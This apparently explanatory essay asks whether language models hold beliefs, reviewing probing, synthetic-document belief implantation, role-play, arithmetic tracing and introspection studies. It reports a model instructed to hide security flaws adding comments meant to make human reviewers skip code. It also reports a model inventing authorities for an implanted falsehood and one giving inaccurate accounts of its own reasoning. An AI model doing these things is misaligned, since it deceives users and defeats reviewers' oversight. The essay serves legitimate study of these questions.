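Here $h$ is the list of numbers that the model produces at one layer, or stage of processing, $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, $h$ has 4,096 numbers. If it had only two, and they were 1.5 and 0.5 above average, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 would give a $z$ of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 92 per cent. Researchers call the direction of $w$ a "truth direction".

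The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the probe to someone trying to tell from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A radiologist can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their hand, even though the hand does not use that information. Whether the model uses the information therefore has to be tested separately.

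### Why the word "not" caused trouble

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do well at telling true sentences from false ones, but the sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, roughly what guessing would produce.

The table suggests how this can happen.

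| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on sentences like the top two can't distinguish truth from a match between city and country. If it has learned to detect the match, it will misclassify the other two.

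Poulis and colleagues tested probes on the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on sentences without "not" were almost perfect on similar sentences. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, they classified nearly all true negated sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true. By the middle of the model's 32 layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. So a probe may fail because researchers applied it at too early a layer, before the model had finished processing the sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already suggested that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

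Poulis and colleagues also tested sums, and sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Their truth became readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simpler tasks did much worse as the number of steps increased. The delay is not very surprising, because people also have to work out a sum before they can accept the answer. The poor transfer is stronger evidence, and suggests that, at least in these small models, no single direction marks everything the model could work out to be true.

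### Training a model on invented documents

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then check whether it took. In April 2025, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described how they did this at Anthropic:

1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which some false claim was true, for example that one should bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350.
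2. A language model listed the kinds of document that might mention this, and wrote many examples of each.
3. It then revised the documents to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers trained another model on about 40,000 of the documents, as though they were ordinary text.

The trained models treated most of the false claims as true, though less reliably for the most implausible ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe on correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. It classified many of the implanted claims as true and many of the real facts as false.

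The results for gravity were mixed. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which would make it an eighth as strong. The model then used the cube law to solve a physics problem. But when they described both laws and asked which was more likely to be right, it picked the square law.

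In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The model sometimes added such comments, although it rejected the claim when asked to compare it with the truth. Putting the claim in the prompt also produced such comments. The implanted state passes a crude version of the use test, but the model doesn't endorse the claim on reflection. People sometimes behave like this too. Someone who sets her kitchen clock five minutes fast may still hurry when she looks at it, though she would tell you the right time if you asked.

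### Which implanted facts held up

Later in 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested implanted claims more thoroughly in *Believe It or Not*. They compared training on invented documents with a persuasive prompt and with a direct edit to the part of the model that seemed to store the fact. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims.

Direct editing did badly throughout. The other two methods led models to use most of the claims in related reasoning. For example, a model trained on the cake documents applied the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

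The researchers told models that they had just learned something false and should answer according to what they "actually believe". They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models often gave up claims from a prompt but mostly kept claims from documents, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Extra thinking time didn't lead them to give up the claims from documents either. One model considered that people commonly recommend 350 degrees and still settled on 450.

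Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted a mixture of true and false claims, trained probes specifically to detect the false ones, and tested those probes on subjects left out of the probes' training data.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the stricter probes catch it? |
|---|---|---|
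| An event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | No |
| An event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | In two of five cases |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Yes |
| An obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Yes |

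A model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can detect. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have responded to traces of this difference.

The most plausible implanted claims guided related reasoning, withstood argument and looked like genuine knowledge inside the model. This is good evidence that an implanted claim can function as a belief, at least on a functionalist view. It also complicates the idea that a program's beliefs are borrowed, because the researchers chose what the model would believe about cakes but didn't believe it themselves. When someone falls for a lie, we say that the belief is her own, even though the liar chose it.

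### Believing and playing along

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever false fact they placed in a labelled part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in that part of the prompt, and tested it on facts it hadn't been trained on. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

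The researchers also used a technique that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards, and counted words like "false" and "mistaken". These words surfaced strongly in connection with a false fact from the prompt in the original model, but in the trained model they surfaced no more than they did for a true fact. The trained model's belief was still weaker than one from ordinary document training when a user repeatedly challenged it. They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, and warned that this made their measure of belief harder to trust.

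In one example, the trained model invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. Nobody had written a routine to make it do this, whereas Abelson and Carroll had to write special routines to get their ideology machine to explain away unwelcome claims.

A model playing a character may show much less change inside. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They measured how far each kind of training moved the probe's reading of such claims, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also challenged each model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether it used the claims in its reasoning. The table gives the results for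 Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller programme that taught the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it concerns claims such as denials of historical atrocities, not the beliefs of Darwin's time. The first two rows show that two models can play the same characters convincingly while only one defends the characters' beliefs with any consistency, and even in that model the internal change was small.

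It is still unclear how far a prompt can change a model's inner state. Sturgeon and colleagues found that describing a character in the prompt had little effect on the readings. But Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts for each fact, and these reversed the result of a standard probe, even though the model gave up the claims when challenged. Perhaps a prompt that argues for a claim has a deeper effect than one that assigns the model a character. It is also possible that the probes detected what the prompt presented as true rather than what the model accepted.

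### How a model adds 36 and 59

Believers also infer some beliefs from others in regular ways. Colby and Faught wrote PARRY's strategies for inference, but a language model's strategies come from training, and researchers have to discover them.

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in its head, without writing out any steps:

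1. One route works with rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets a total somewhere near 92.
2. Another route uses the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough route narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 means the total is 95.

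When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Nothing in their trace matched this. The model had presumably learned the explanation from people teaching arithmetic, but no one had taught it the method it used.

The last-digit route was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The prompt didn't ask for a sum, but the year is 1959 plus 36, which again means adding a 6 and a 9. This is some evidence that the model uses a general strategy for more than one kind of question.

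The researchers traced these routes through a simplified stand-in for the model that doesn't match it exactly. They checked parts of the explanation by changing states in the original model. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The model's mistaken description shows that we can't discover how a model reasons just by asking it, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about arithmetic. A native speaker of English may also invent a rule she has never used if you ask her why "big red bus" sounds better than "red big bus".

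### Can a model report its own states?

Another Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether a model's reports about itself ever depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey recorded a model's activity on the same text in capitals and in ordinary type. The difference between the two recordings gave a pattern associated with capitals. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activity, sometimes added the pattern, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

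In a successful trial, the model reported an inserted thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did this before it had written anything else on the subject, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It made no false reports in 100 trials with no insertion. Weak patterns usually went unnoticed, and overly strong ones could make the model incoherent.

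A different experiment tested whether a model can tell which words it meant to produce. Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, then wrote "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had added the pattern for bread to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

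A success rate of 20 per cent is too low to rely on what a model reports about itself, but the absence of false alarms makes luck an unlikely explanation for the successes. The results show that some reports depend on inner states in roughly the right way, but not that the reports about arithmetic do, or that the model feels anything. A model could also have beliefs without being able to report them, as dogs presumably do.

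### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that models have beliefs is that the beliefs they express depend so much on context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into this problem when they looked for clear examples of a model lying. A lie contradicts what the liar believes, so they needed to know what the model believed at the time.

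Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen, and they found it hard to get it to say otherwise. Other prompts gave it a part in a story, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it back to being Gemini. The effect of the first prompt also disappeared when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answer wasn't a lie.

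Some researchers think a model's beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, and harder to work out. If we know that a dog is hungry and it goes to the cupboard, we can infer that it believes there is food inside. We are much less sure what a model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, a model also only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no other action to show which statement it believes. This is less of a problem with agents. If a coding agent reports that a program works but keeps trying to fix it, we have some reason to discount the report.

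One reply is that people's beliefs vary too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody is perfectly coherent, and that we attribute beliefs to people because they are coherent enough. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a person's beliefs can be indefinite. Someone who says she left her keycard at home may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

The reply is quite convincing in the case of Gemini's identity. A model has little independent evidence about which company made it, so accepting the answer given in its prompt may be reasonable. Someone who woke up in hospital with no memory would probably accept the name on her wristband.

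The case that a language model has beliefs is weaker when the model adopts the politics of whoever is asking, because a user's views on taxation are not much evidence about taxation. When a person agrees with everyone she meets, we start to doubt that she has any political opinions.

Whether a model has beliefs may depend on the subject. The experiment with Darwin suggests that a model can keep track of ordinary facts even while it says something else, which is how we would expect a belief to behave. There is much less evidence that models have settled opinions about politics. McCarthy thought we should attribute mental qualities one at a time, and the same caution makes sense for beliefs about different subjects.

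### Chalmers on reading attitudes from a mechanism

Most of these methods test one claim at a time. In the 2025 paper with the earthquake example, Chalmers proposed a more ambitious goal, which he calls "thought logging". A log would record a system's attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals, as they change over time. At a given moment, a travel assistant's log might include the belief that the last train has gone, the goal of getting the user to Toronto by Friday, and an estimated 70 per cent chance of finding a seat on a flight.

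Chalmers treats this as a version of the old problem of working out someone's beliefs from scratch. The evidence would include the system's internal processes and its relation to its surroundings, as well as its behaviour. To infer attitudes from this evidence, we need a theory of which facts about a mechanism give a state its content and make it a belief or a goal. He looks mainly to the information a state carries and how the system uses it. For example, a state that carries information about trains might count as a belief because the system uses it when choosing how to reach its goals.

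Existing tools would supply only parts of such a log. Researchers can use probes to test for a proposition they chose in advance, but not to find one they hadn't thought of. Other methods break a model's activity into features without a list of propositions, and one such feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But its activity doesn't tell us whether the model believes the bridge is in San Francisco, wants to visit it, or is only continuing a story about it. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions but, as the sum showed, may not describe how the model reached its answer.

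A log of inner states might also leave out beliefs that we find useful to attribute. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, even though each may come from a separate search and the program may have no state that represents that kind of move. Dennett gives a similar example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early.
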